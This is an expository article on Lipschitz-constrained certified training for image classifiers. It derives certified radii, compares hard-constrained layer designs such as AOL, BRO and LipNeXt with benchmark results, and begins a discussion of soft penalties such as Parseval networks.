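# Hard and soft Lipschitz constraints in certified training, and the slack parameter that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy

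## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

Certified training is a family of methods for building classifiers whose predictions come with a proof that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the predicted class. Some of these methods rely on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. Some use layers that stay within a fixed Lipschitz bound regardless of their weights, which makes the bound a hard constraint. Others impose a soft constraint by influencing the bound through the training loss. With either approach, the network usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the proof succeeds for more inputs. Parameters of the loss, including one called slack, control this trade-off.

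The proofs address a weakness that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described in image classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x that changes the predicted class, although a person would see no difference between x and x + δ. The size of δ here is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Many defences followed, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, describes a common pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks and then a stronger or better-tuned attack weakens it. A proof avoids this pattern because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

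### The constant and the product bound

A classifier with C classes computes C scores, the logits, which form a vector F(x) = (F₁(x), …, F_C(x)). It predicts the class with the highest score. The score vector is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which F can stretch a distance. (The predicted class itself jumps at a decision boundary, so a "Lipschitz classifier" always means a classifier with Lipschitz scores.)

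Finding the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy. A linear layer maps x to Wx + b. The bias b cancels when one subtracts two outputs, and W stretches a difference by at most its largest singular value, the spectral norm ‖W‖. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, has constant 1. If one map stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two in sequence stretch them by at most L₁L₂. For a plain chain of layers this gives the product bound:

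L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖.

When a network adds the outputs of two branches, their Lipschitz constants add. Nearly all standard layers have a finite constant, the main exception being transformer attention layers. The product of the layers' constants is a true upper bound only if the software does not underestimate any of the norms, but underestimates can occur in practice.

### The certificate

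Suppose the network F predicts class y at x with logit margin M, the score of y minus the highest other score. Changing the input by δ changes the scores by a vector a = F(x + δ) − F(x), whose length is at most L‖δ‖ by the Lipschitz property. Another class j can overtake y only if the gap F_y − F_j closes. That gap changes by a_y − a_j, which depends on only two entries of a.

The worst case puts the whole permitted length into those two entries, in equal parts and with opposite signs. F_y falls by L‖δ‖/√2, F_j rises by the same amount, and the gap shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖. No other vector of that length can do more damage, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a_y − a_j is the inner product of a with a vector that has one entry +1, one entry −1 and zeros elsewhere, and that vector has length √2. The prediction therefore stands for every perturbation shorter than

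r = M / (√2 · L).

This r is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, and the real distance may be much larger. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius r around x, so if the network misclassifies x, it gives every point in the ball the same wrong label.

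The single factor √2 · L has to allow for the worst pair of classes. A separate constant for each pair can do better. Let K_yj be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the single function F_y − F_j. Then the gap between y and j shrinks by at most K_yj‖δ‖, and the radius becomes

r = the smallest value of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / K_yj over all classes j other than y.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this version. The pair constants take little computation when the last layer is linear. If w_y and w_j are rows of the last weight matrix and L_sub is the product bound for all earlier layers, then K_yj = L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖ is a valid choice, which Tsuzuku and colleagues used in their experiments. Since ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer, the pairwise radius is never smaller than the one from the full product bound.

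The √2 often causes confusion when comparing papers. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition for two classes as εK < |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|, without the √2. This is correct if K is the constant of the difference F₁ − F₂, but a reader who takes K for the constant of the whole score vector will get a certified radius that is too large by a factor of √2. The paper's tables list the largest pairwise constant, so some networks made entirely of 1-Lipschitz layers (layers that cannot stretch any distance) have a listed constant of √2.

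Once L is known, certifying an input takes one forward pass and a division. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, so its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it can require as many as 100,000 samples per input. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every output the network can produce for perturbed versions of one input. This calculation must be repeated for each input, while the Lipschitz bound is computed once for the whole network.

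### A worked example

If a network has L = 1 and the top score on an image leads by 0.30, the certified radius is 0.30 / 1.414 = 0.212.

Whether that is enough depends on the test. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the customary radius is 36/255, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Losch and colleagues also report 72/255 and 108/255. A perturbation of length 36/255 could be one colour value of one pixel moved by 36 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it comes to about two thirds of a step each. (On MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, the usual radii are 0.3 and 1.58.)

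| Test radius | As a decimal | Margin required when L = 1 | Image with margin 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 | passes |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 | fails |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 | fails |

Failing means only that the proof does not reach that far. There may be no adversarial perturbation of length 0.282 at all.

Pair constants would increase the radius slightly here. Suppose the runner-up trails by 0.30 with a pair constant of 1.2, and the third class trails by 0.33 with a pair constant of 1.4. Dividing each gap by its constant gives 0.250 and 0.236. The radius is the smaller quotient, so it rises from 0.212 to 0.236, and the third class now limits it instead of the runner-up.

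Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 multiplies every score by 100 and leaves every prediction unchanged. The margin becomes 30, the Lipschitz constant becomes 100, and the radius is still 30 / (1.414 · 100) = 0.212. Dividing any network's scores by its product bound likewise gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same certificates, so a Lipschitz constant can't be used to judge robustness without the corresponding margin.

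This qualifies a remark in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, while small bounds guarantee that none can appear. A small bound does rule out large changes in the output, but it guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only when the bound is small relative to the margin.

Real networks show the effect in both directions. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two classifiers. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet had a margin of 10.2 at the image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34. In the other direction, Losch and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results in which a network with a largest pairwise constant of 709 certifies 61.3% of test images at 36/255, and one with a constant of √2 certifies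 64.4%. The percentages are close even though the constants differ by a factor of about 500, but the architectures also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

The invariance holds for a finished network, but a training loss depends on the scale of the scores, and much of the dispute over small and large constants starts from this dependence. The units of the input also matter. A preprocessing step that multiplies pixel values by five also multiplies the constant by five, and the radius has to be in the same input units as the constant.

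### Clean accuracy, certified robust accuracy and tightness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius ε is the share it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Leino and colleagues call this verified-robust accuracy. CRA cannot exceed clean accuracy or increase as ε grows.

CRA is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network is correct and keeps its prediction throughout the ball. An attack gives an upper bound, because any input on which it succeeds is not robust. In their CIFAR-10 experiment at a radius of 36/255, Leino and colleagues trained a network with the Lipschitz bound built into its loss. It had a clean accuracy of 77.0%, an accuracy of 69.2% under attack and a CRA of 58.4%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 58.4% and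 69.2%.

Part of such a gap comes from the Lipschitz bound being larger than the Lipschitz constant. Tightness measures this as an empirical lower bound on the constant divided by the upper bound used in the certificate, usually given as a percentage. For the lower bound, Losch and colleagues draw 4,000 pairs of training images and alter both images in each pair over 1,000 optimisation steps to maximise the change in a logit difference per unit of distance. The network attains the largest ratio they find, so the constant cannot be smaller. A better search might find a larger ratio, so the true tightness is at least the reported value.

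For the networks of Leino and colleagues, the tightness was 83% on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. They calculated that using the lower bound instead of the upper one would raise the CIFAR-10 network's CRA from 58% to 64%. This increase shows roughly how much a perfect bound could add, but the 64% is not certified, because the lower bound may be too low.

### Why an ordinary network has a useless bound

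In the same experiment, a network with ordinary training had higher clean accuracy, at 85.7%. For this network, 31.9% of test images withstood the attack, but its CRA was 0.0%.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the product bound small. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margins of correctly classified examples grow, and larger weights easily produce larger margins. The bound also multiplies across layers, so twenty layers with a spectral norm of 3 each have a product bound of about 3.5 billion. This bound is larger than the true constant unless each layer stretches its input in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two layers together leave every input unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, but the product bound is 100.

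*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports layer-by-layer bounds for two image classifiers, 2.51 × 10³ for AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for the deeper GoogleNet. The largest ratios of output change to input change found between sampled inputs were 7.32 × 10⁻³ and 4.84 × 10⁻², respectively. Sampling can easily miss the worst direction, so the true constants may be well above those ratios. But with a bound near 10¹³, even a logit margin of 10 would certify a radius smaller than 10⁻¹². The constants for the individual layers were tight in this calculation, so the looseness comes from multiplying them.

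For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the certified radius and the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack found into three factors. Their computed bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope near each image instead would have tightened the bound by a further factor of only 1.13. The remaining gap was a factor of 1.82. All three factors are estimates, because a search for steep slopes can miss the steepest. Their product, about 82, is close to the ratio between the median length of a successful attack, 0.97, and the median certified radius, 0.012.

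So most of the looseness came from the product bound, and hardly any from using one constant for the whole input space. But the product bound's looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. When Tsuzuku and colleagues retrained the network with the bound in the training loss, the factor of 39.9 fell to 1.42. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the typical length of the perturbations with which the attack had broken the ordinary network.

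## Hard constraints: layers that cannot exceed the bound

The network that Tsuzuku and colleagues retrained had a small product bound because the loss rewarded one. With a hard constraint, the bound holds whatever the loss rewards. The optimiser adjusts free parameters θ, a fixed map Φ turns them into weights, and the layer computes Wx + b with

W = Φ(θ), where ‖Φ(θ)‖ ≤ 1 for every θ.

This holds throughout training, from the random initial values to the final ones. If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, the product bound of the whole network is at most 1. Another kind of hard constraint doesn't use Φ. Instead, the optimiser updates W directly but keeps it orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so multiplying a vector by W doesn't change its length. A few constructions include the activation, and in those the whole layer must be 1-Lipschitz for every θ.

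Φ has to be part of the network during training, so that the gradient of the loss accounts for its effect. Dividing each weight matrix of an ordinary network by its spectral norm after training would also shrink the range of the outputs, and with it the margins, as Prach and Lampert (2022) point out in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*.

### From a free matrix to a 1-Lipschitz matrix

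Let θ be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its singular values are 1.618 and 0.618, so it stretches vectors in one direction by a factor of 1.618 and shrinks vectors in the perpendicular direction to 0.618 of their length.

Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by its largest singular value, Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖. Both singular values shrink by the same factor, to 1 and 0.382, so the direction that was already weak becomes weaker. The usual way to find ‖θ‖ is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by θ and θᵀ until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so dividing by it before it has converged leaves the layer's norm above 1.

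The almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert rescales each column separately and needs no iteration. The entries of θᵀθ are the inner products between the columns of θ. AOL adds up the absolute values in each row of θᵀθ and divides the corresponding column of θ by the square root of the sum:

Φ(θ) = θD, where D is diagonal and D_ii = (Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij)^(−1/2).

To see why the norm is at most 1, let v be any vector of length 1 and let w = Dv. Then ‖θw‖² is the sum of (θᵀθ)_ij · w_i · w_j over all i and j. Since 2|w_i w_j| ≤ w_i² + w_j², this sum is at most Σ_i (Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij) · w_i², which equals Σ_i v_i² = 1 by the choice of D.

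In the example, θᵀθ is [[1, 1], [1, 2]], with row sums 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of θ by √2 and √3 gives [[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]], whose singular values are 1 and 0.408. With more columns, the largest singular value can fall below 1. For example, AOL turns three columns of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 120° to each other, into a matrix of norm 0.866. If the columns of θ are orthogonal, the result is an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. Matrices far from that case produce smaller outputs and hence smaller margins, so training tends to move away from them. Prach and Lampert inspected a convolution in a trained network and found that its matrix J had JᵀJ close to the identity, although the method does not require this.

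Orthogonalisation sets every singular value to 1. The Björck iteration does this with matrix products alone. It starts from a matrix A of norm at most 1 and repeats

A ← A · (I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

Each pass replaces every singular value σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which leaves 1 unchanged and raises smaller values towards it. Starting from the spectrally normalised matrix, five passes take the smaller singular value from 0.382 to 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997. The limit is [[0.894, 0.447], [−0.447, 0.894]], which is a rotation by 26.6° and the closest orthogonal matrix to θ. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) computes the same kind of matrix as θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), using Newton's method for the inverse square root.

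Other maps produce an orthogonal matrix without computing the nearest one. Two of them start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. The matrix exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is then orthogonal, because exp(A)ᵀ · exp(A) = exp(−A) · exp(A) = I. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use this map and cut the series off after a fixed number of terms. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, uses a matrix inverse instead of a series. The inverse always exists because a real skew-symmetric matrix has no eigenvalue −1. In the example, A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so the exponential is a rotation by one radian and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 90°.

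| Construction | Result for [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | Singular values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | 1.618 and 0.618 |
| Spectral normalisation | [[0.618, 0.618], [0, 0.618]] | 1 and 0.382 |
| AOL | [[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]] | 1 and 0.408 |
| Björck, LOT | [[0.894, 0.447], [−0.447, 0.894]] | 1 and 1 |
| Exponential (SOC) | [[0.540, 0.841], [−0.841, 0.540]] | 1 and 1 |
| Cayley | [[0, −1], [1, 0]] | 1 and 1 |

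The block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO), which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, works with reflections. Its free parameter is a tall matrix V with m rows and n columns, and

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so W = I − 2P reverses the part of a vector inside that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since P² = P, W² = I − 4P + 4P = I. W is also symmetric, so WᵀW = W² = I, which means W is orthogonal. If V is the single column (1, 1), then W is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], which turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

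V must not be square. The columns of the 2×2 example matrix would span the whole plane, and W would be −I whatever the entries were. A tall V also reduces computation, because the only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which is n × n. However, a single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. It has exactly n eigenvalues of −1 and m − n of 1, which rules out the rotations in the table. Two reflections in a row can make a rotation, though, and Lai and colleagues rely on depth to compensate.

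### Why orthogonal weights help

Every matrix in the table except the unconstrained one satisfies the hard constraint, and each of these would get the same bound of 1 as a single layer. They differ when layers are stacked. A spectrally normalised matrix preserves the length of vectors along one direction and shrinks vectors along the others, and the direction in which one layer preserves length rarely lines up with that of the next.

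Suppose ten copies of the example matrix are stacked with a random rotation between them. After spectral normalisation, each layer reduces the squared length of a vector on average to (1 + 0.382²)/2 = 0.573 of its previous value, so after ten layers the typical length is 6% of the original. For the AOL version it is 7%, and for any orthogonal version it is 100%. Trained layers aren't random, so these figures only illustrate the tendency.

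The gradient shrinks in the same way. Backpropagation multiplies it by Wᵀ at each layer, and Wᵀ has the same singular values as W. The early layers of a deep bounded network may therefore receive almost no training signal, which is the gradient attenuation that orthogonal layers prevent. The shrinkage also reduces the certified radius, because the certificate divides the margin by a bound of 1 even if the ten layers shrink every input difference to a fraction of its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the product bound is exact for them.

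A linear layer can preserve the length of every vector only if its output dimension is at least as large as its input dimension. A CIFAR-10 classifier maps 3,072 numbers to ten scores, so it must discard some information. A matrix with more columns than rows can at best be semi-orthogonal, with WWᵀ = I. It then preserves the length of vectors in its row space and shortens all others.

ReLU can undo the benefit because it passes back no gradient where its input is negative. MaxMin avoids this by splitting the activations into pairs and putting the larger number in each pair first. It only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector and of the gradient. GroupSort does the same with groups of any size.

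The absolute value |x| shows how much the choice of activation can matter. A network can compute it by spreading x over two units, as (x, −x)/√2, and then combining them, with weight vectors of length 1 in both steps. MaxMin turns the two units into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|. With ReLU, one unit is always zero, and the same arrangement can produce at most |x|/2. This halves the slope and any margin that depends on it. According to Brau and colleagues, no stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can both represent the absolute value and preserve the gradient norm.

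### Layers that include the activation

ReLU does less harm in a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

f(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

For two inputs x and x′, each ReLU unit passes on a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the difference in its input. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of these fractions, then f(x) − f(x′) = (I − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀΛθ)(x − x′). The eigenvalues of θᵀΛθ lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², so those of I − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀΛθ lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. With the example matrix and both units active, the singular values of I − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀΛθ are 1 and 0.708. With both units inactive, the layer returns its input unchanged, so an inactive ReLU does not block the gradient.

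CPL has to estimate ‖θ‖, usually by the power method. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), named after semidefinite programming, replaces that one number by the row sums from AOL:

f(x) = x − 2θT⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b), where T is diagonal and T_ii = Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij.

This gives each hidden unit its own scale, and the full version adds trainable factors that adjust the sums. Without those factors, the example matrix has row sums 2 and 3, and the singular values are 1 and 0.667 when both units are active. This result is slightly worse than CPL's, but the method needs no iteration.

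Sandwich layers, also known as LBDN (Lipschitz-bounded deep networks), put an activation σ between two jointly constrained matrices. A version of the Cayley transform produces a pair A, B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, and the layer is Aᵀσ(Bx + b) times a constant that can be as large as 2. For unit vectors u and v, the condition on A and B gives ‖Au + Bv‖² ≤ 2. With Λ as before, 2(Au)ᵀΛ(Bv) is at most half of ‖Au + Bv‖², hence at most 1, as the 1-Lipschitz property of 2Aᵀσ(Bx + b) requires. If the factor of 2 is split evenly, each matrix is multiplied by √2 and may have a norm above 1. The plain product bound could then be as high as 2, even though the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

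### What convolutions change

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and applies it at every position. It is still a linear map, but its full matrix is too large to orthogonalise at every training step. For a layer with 32 channels on a 32 × 32 image, the matrix has 32,768 rows and as many columns.

Constraining only the kernel of a convolutional layer does not enforce the bound on the layer. The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1)/√2 has Euclidean norm 1, but it multiplies a constant signal by √2 because neighbouring positions overlap and each input value is used twice. A constraint on the kernel carries over to the layer only if the stride equals the kernel width, so that no positions overlap.

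AOL solves the problem with another closed formula. The inner products between the columns of the large matrix reduce to a convolution of the kernel with itself, so the scale factors depend on the kernel and not on the image size. Prach and Lampert also show that the bound holds for every common kind of padding, the values that replace missing neighbours at the edge of the image. After training, the factors become part of the kernel, and the layer runs as an ordinary convolution. Spectral normalisation can apply the power method directly to the convolution, and its divisor also becomes part of the kernel.

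Orthogonal layers are harder to extend to convolutions. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) composes the kernel from small ones of sizes 1×2, 2×1 and 1×1, each built from matrices orthogonalised by the Björck iteration. SOC applies the exponential series to the convolution itself, by repeatedly convolving the image with a skew-symmetric kernel and adding up the terms of the series. No single small kernel has the same effect, so SOC needs all these convolutions at inference as well.

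Cayley, LOT and BRO layers use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the kernel wraps around from one edge of the image to the other, a convolution with c channels in and out multiplies the channel values at each frequency by a separate c × c complex matrix. The Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a constant, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all of these matrices are. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 of them, though symmetry halves the number that need computing. Transforming the constrained matrices back would give a kernel as large as the image, so the network multiplies in the frequency domain, which takes two Fourier transforms per layer, even at inference.

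Wrapping around mixes pixels from the left and right edges of a photograph, which are unrelated. BRO therefore pads the image with zeros before the transform and usually removes the padding afterwards. Removing it discards some of the signal, so the layer no longer preserves the norm exactly, but it cannot increase the norm, so the bound of 1 still holds.

| Layer | Extra work in training | A convolution at inference |
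| --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral normalisation | power method | one ordinary convolution |
| AOL | convolution of the kernel with itself | one ordinary convolution |
| BCOP | several Björck orthogonalisations | one ordinary convolution |
| SOC | one convolution per term of the series | the same series |
| Cayley | one c × c inversion per frequency | two Fourier transforms and a product per frequency |
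| LOT | Newton's method at each frequency | as for Cayley |
| BRO | one n × n inversion per frequency | as for Cayley |
| CPL | power method and a second convolution | two ordinary convolutions |
| SLL | AOL sums and a second convolution | two ordinary convolutions |

Building a layer's weights can take more computation than applying them. For a batch of b images of size s × s with c channels, Lai and colleagues count about b·s²·c² multiplications to apply any of the Fourier-based layers. Building the weights takes about s²·c³ for Cayley, 4s²·c³ per Newton step for LOT, and s²·c³·(n/m) for BRO. In their larger CIFAR-10 network, c is 512, b is 256 and n/m is one half. Ignoring constant factors, building the BRO weights then takes as many multiplications as applying them. Cayley would take twice as many, and LOT eight times as many per Newton step. Software that stores the finished matrices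 doesn't have to rebuild them at inference.

### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a 1-Lipschitz architecture of the same name that uses neither the map nor the convolution. Its trainable weights are orthogonal matrices from the start, and the optimiser rotates them instead of adding to them.

Suppose W is the identity and the gradient of the loss is G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. An ordinary step of size 0.1 gives I − 0.1G, which has singular values 0.951 and 0.851 and so is no longer orthogonal. The manifold update first removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths, leaving the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2 = [[0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]]. It then multiplies W by the exponential of −0.1 times this matrix, which is a rotation by 0.05 radians. W stays orthogonal because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

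SOC also uses an exponential, but it takes the exponential of the whole weight matrix, which may be large. Here the exponential is of a single small step, so a few terms of the series suffice. Hu and colleagues stop after the square when the norm of the step (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, after the cube when it is below 0.25, and after the fourth power when it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger steps. The step in the example has a norm of 0.071, so the cube would be the last term. The small errors accumulate, and the weights drift slightly away from orthogonality. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), a singular value decomposition resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Without the reset, CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

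This update works for square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no counterpart for convolution kernels. LipNeXt uses shifts instead. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a sixteenth of them move one pixel left, another sixteenth right, another up and another down, and the transposed matrix undoes the mixing. Another orthogonal matrix and an activation complete the block. Shifting pixels only reorders numbers, so it preserves length. Over many blocks, information travels across the image as it would through a stack of 3×3 convolutions. The shifts are essential, since CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 was 53.6% without them. Shifting all channels gave 67.4%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a loss of information about position.

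They justify the design with a theorem. A single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves lengths only if its k × k kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, in which case it is a shift. The published proof has a gap. It shows that the squared entries sum to 1 and the entries themselves sum to 1 or −1, but the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also meets both conditions, and it preserves lengths on a ring of three pixels. The theorem still holds for images at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high (5 for a 3×3 kernel), because each overlap between the kernel and a shifted copy of itself must then be zero on its own.

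The activation takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. When the share is one half, it equals MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. It improved CRA at 36/255 only slightly over MaxMin, from 72.7% to 73.2%.

### What the newest networks reach

Lai and colleagues built their layers into a network called BRONet, which has an initial convolution, a backbone of BRO convolutions, a step that reduces the resolution, and a series of orthogonal dense layers. The initial convolution, and on ImageNet six more layers after it, are not hard-constrained. The researchers got better results by leaving the weights of these layers free and controlling their norm through the training loss.

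The table lists clean accuracy and CRA in percent. Lai and colleagues trained BRONet with their own logit-annealing loss, while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with an older loss called EMMA, which adjusts the scores of the wrong classes. "Generated" means the training set also contained images from a diffusion model, 4 million of them for BRONet on CIFAR-10 and 2 million on ImageNet. The LipNeXt results on ImageNet cover only the smallest of the three radii.

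| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | none | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
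| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | none | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64M | none | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | none | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | none | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | none | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | none | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

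At similar size and without extra data, LipNeXt has higher CRA than BRONet at every radius on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with the clearest gains at larger radii. Making LipNeXt four times larger improves all its results on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the larger network gains clean accuracy but loses 2.6 points of CRA at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. An older AOL network with 136 million parameters, trained with a loss that required large margins, still has the highest CRA at that radius among the networks without extra data, 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

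Extra data can matter more than the choice between these two architectures. On CIFAR-10, training on generated images raises BRONet's CRA at 36/255 by 7.7 points, while BRONet and the LipNeXt of similar size differ by only 0.6 points without them. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves CRA at 36/255 by 3 points over earlier work. Its lead over BRONet trained on generated images is only 0.5 points (41.2% against 40.7%). In that comparison, LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters but uses no extra data.

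Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for a test radius of 1, about seven times 36/255. The 2-billion-parameter network reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA. The only earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison at this radius, the 51-million-parameter LiResNet, reached 18.8% and 14.2%. Because LiResNet is so much smaller, the gap can't be credited to the new layers alone. But the new layers make the larger size practical. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one epoch took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt uses only matrix products and shifts, which run in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas the Fourier-based layers require complex numbers at higher precision.

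Lai and colleagues measured how much each change in BRONet contributed on ImageNet. They started from LiResNet, whose convolutions have no hard constraint, with a CRA of 35.3% at 36/255. The new loss raised CRA to 36.6%, changing how the network reduces resolution raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO layers raised it to 37.6%. They also compared backbone layers on CIFAR-10, keeping the generated data and the new loss the same. BRO reached 78.3%, SOC 78.2%, and the convolutions without a hard constraint 78.1%.

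## Soft constraints: penalising the bound or training against it

In that last comparison, the convolutions without a hard constraint came within 0.2 points of the BRO layers. Their design doesn't limit their norms, but a soft constraint kept the norms small. Under a soft constraint, the optimiser can still reach weights with a large Lipschitz bound, but a large bound raises the training loss.

The term "soft constraint" covers two different methods. One adds an orthogonality penalty, which pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one regardless of the network's margins. The other computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant at every training step and uses it in the classification loss, so that training balances the bound against each training example's margin.

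### A penalty on the weights

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, add a penalty for each hidden layer:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when WᵀW = I and grows as the singular values move away from 1. (If W has more columns than rows, WᵀW cannot equal I. But ‖WWᵀ − I‖² differs from ‖WᵀW − I‖² only by a constant, so the same penalty then makes the rows orthonormal.)

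The gradient of R is 2β · W(WᵀW − I). A gradient step of size η therefore gives

W ← (1 + c)W − c · WWᵀW, with c = 2ηβ.

The Björck iteration, A ← A · (I + ½(I − AᵀA)), expands to 1.5A − 0.5AAᵀA, so one gradient step on the penalty is one Björck iteration if c = ½. The published gradient in *Parseval Networks* lacks the factor of 2, which makes c equal to β in the paper's update.

That update turns a singular value σ into (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = ½, the smaller singular value of the example matrix, 0.382 after spectral normalisation, rises to 0.545 in one step. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, which raises it only to 0.3821. When σ is near 1, each update multiplies its distance from 1 by about 1 − 2β, so halving that distance takes about 1,150 updates, or three epochs at their batch size. The classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the singular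 values end up close to 1 without reaching it. Repeating the update until convergence after every training step would keep the weights orthogonal and make the method a hard constraint, but the researchers thought this would take too much computation.

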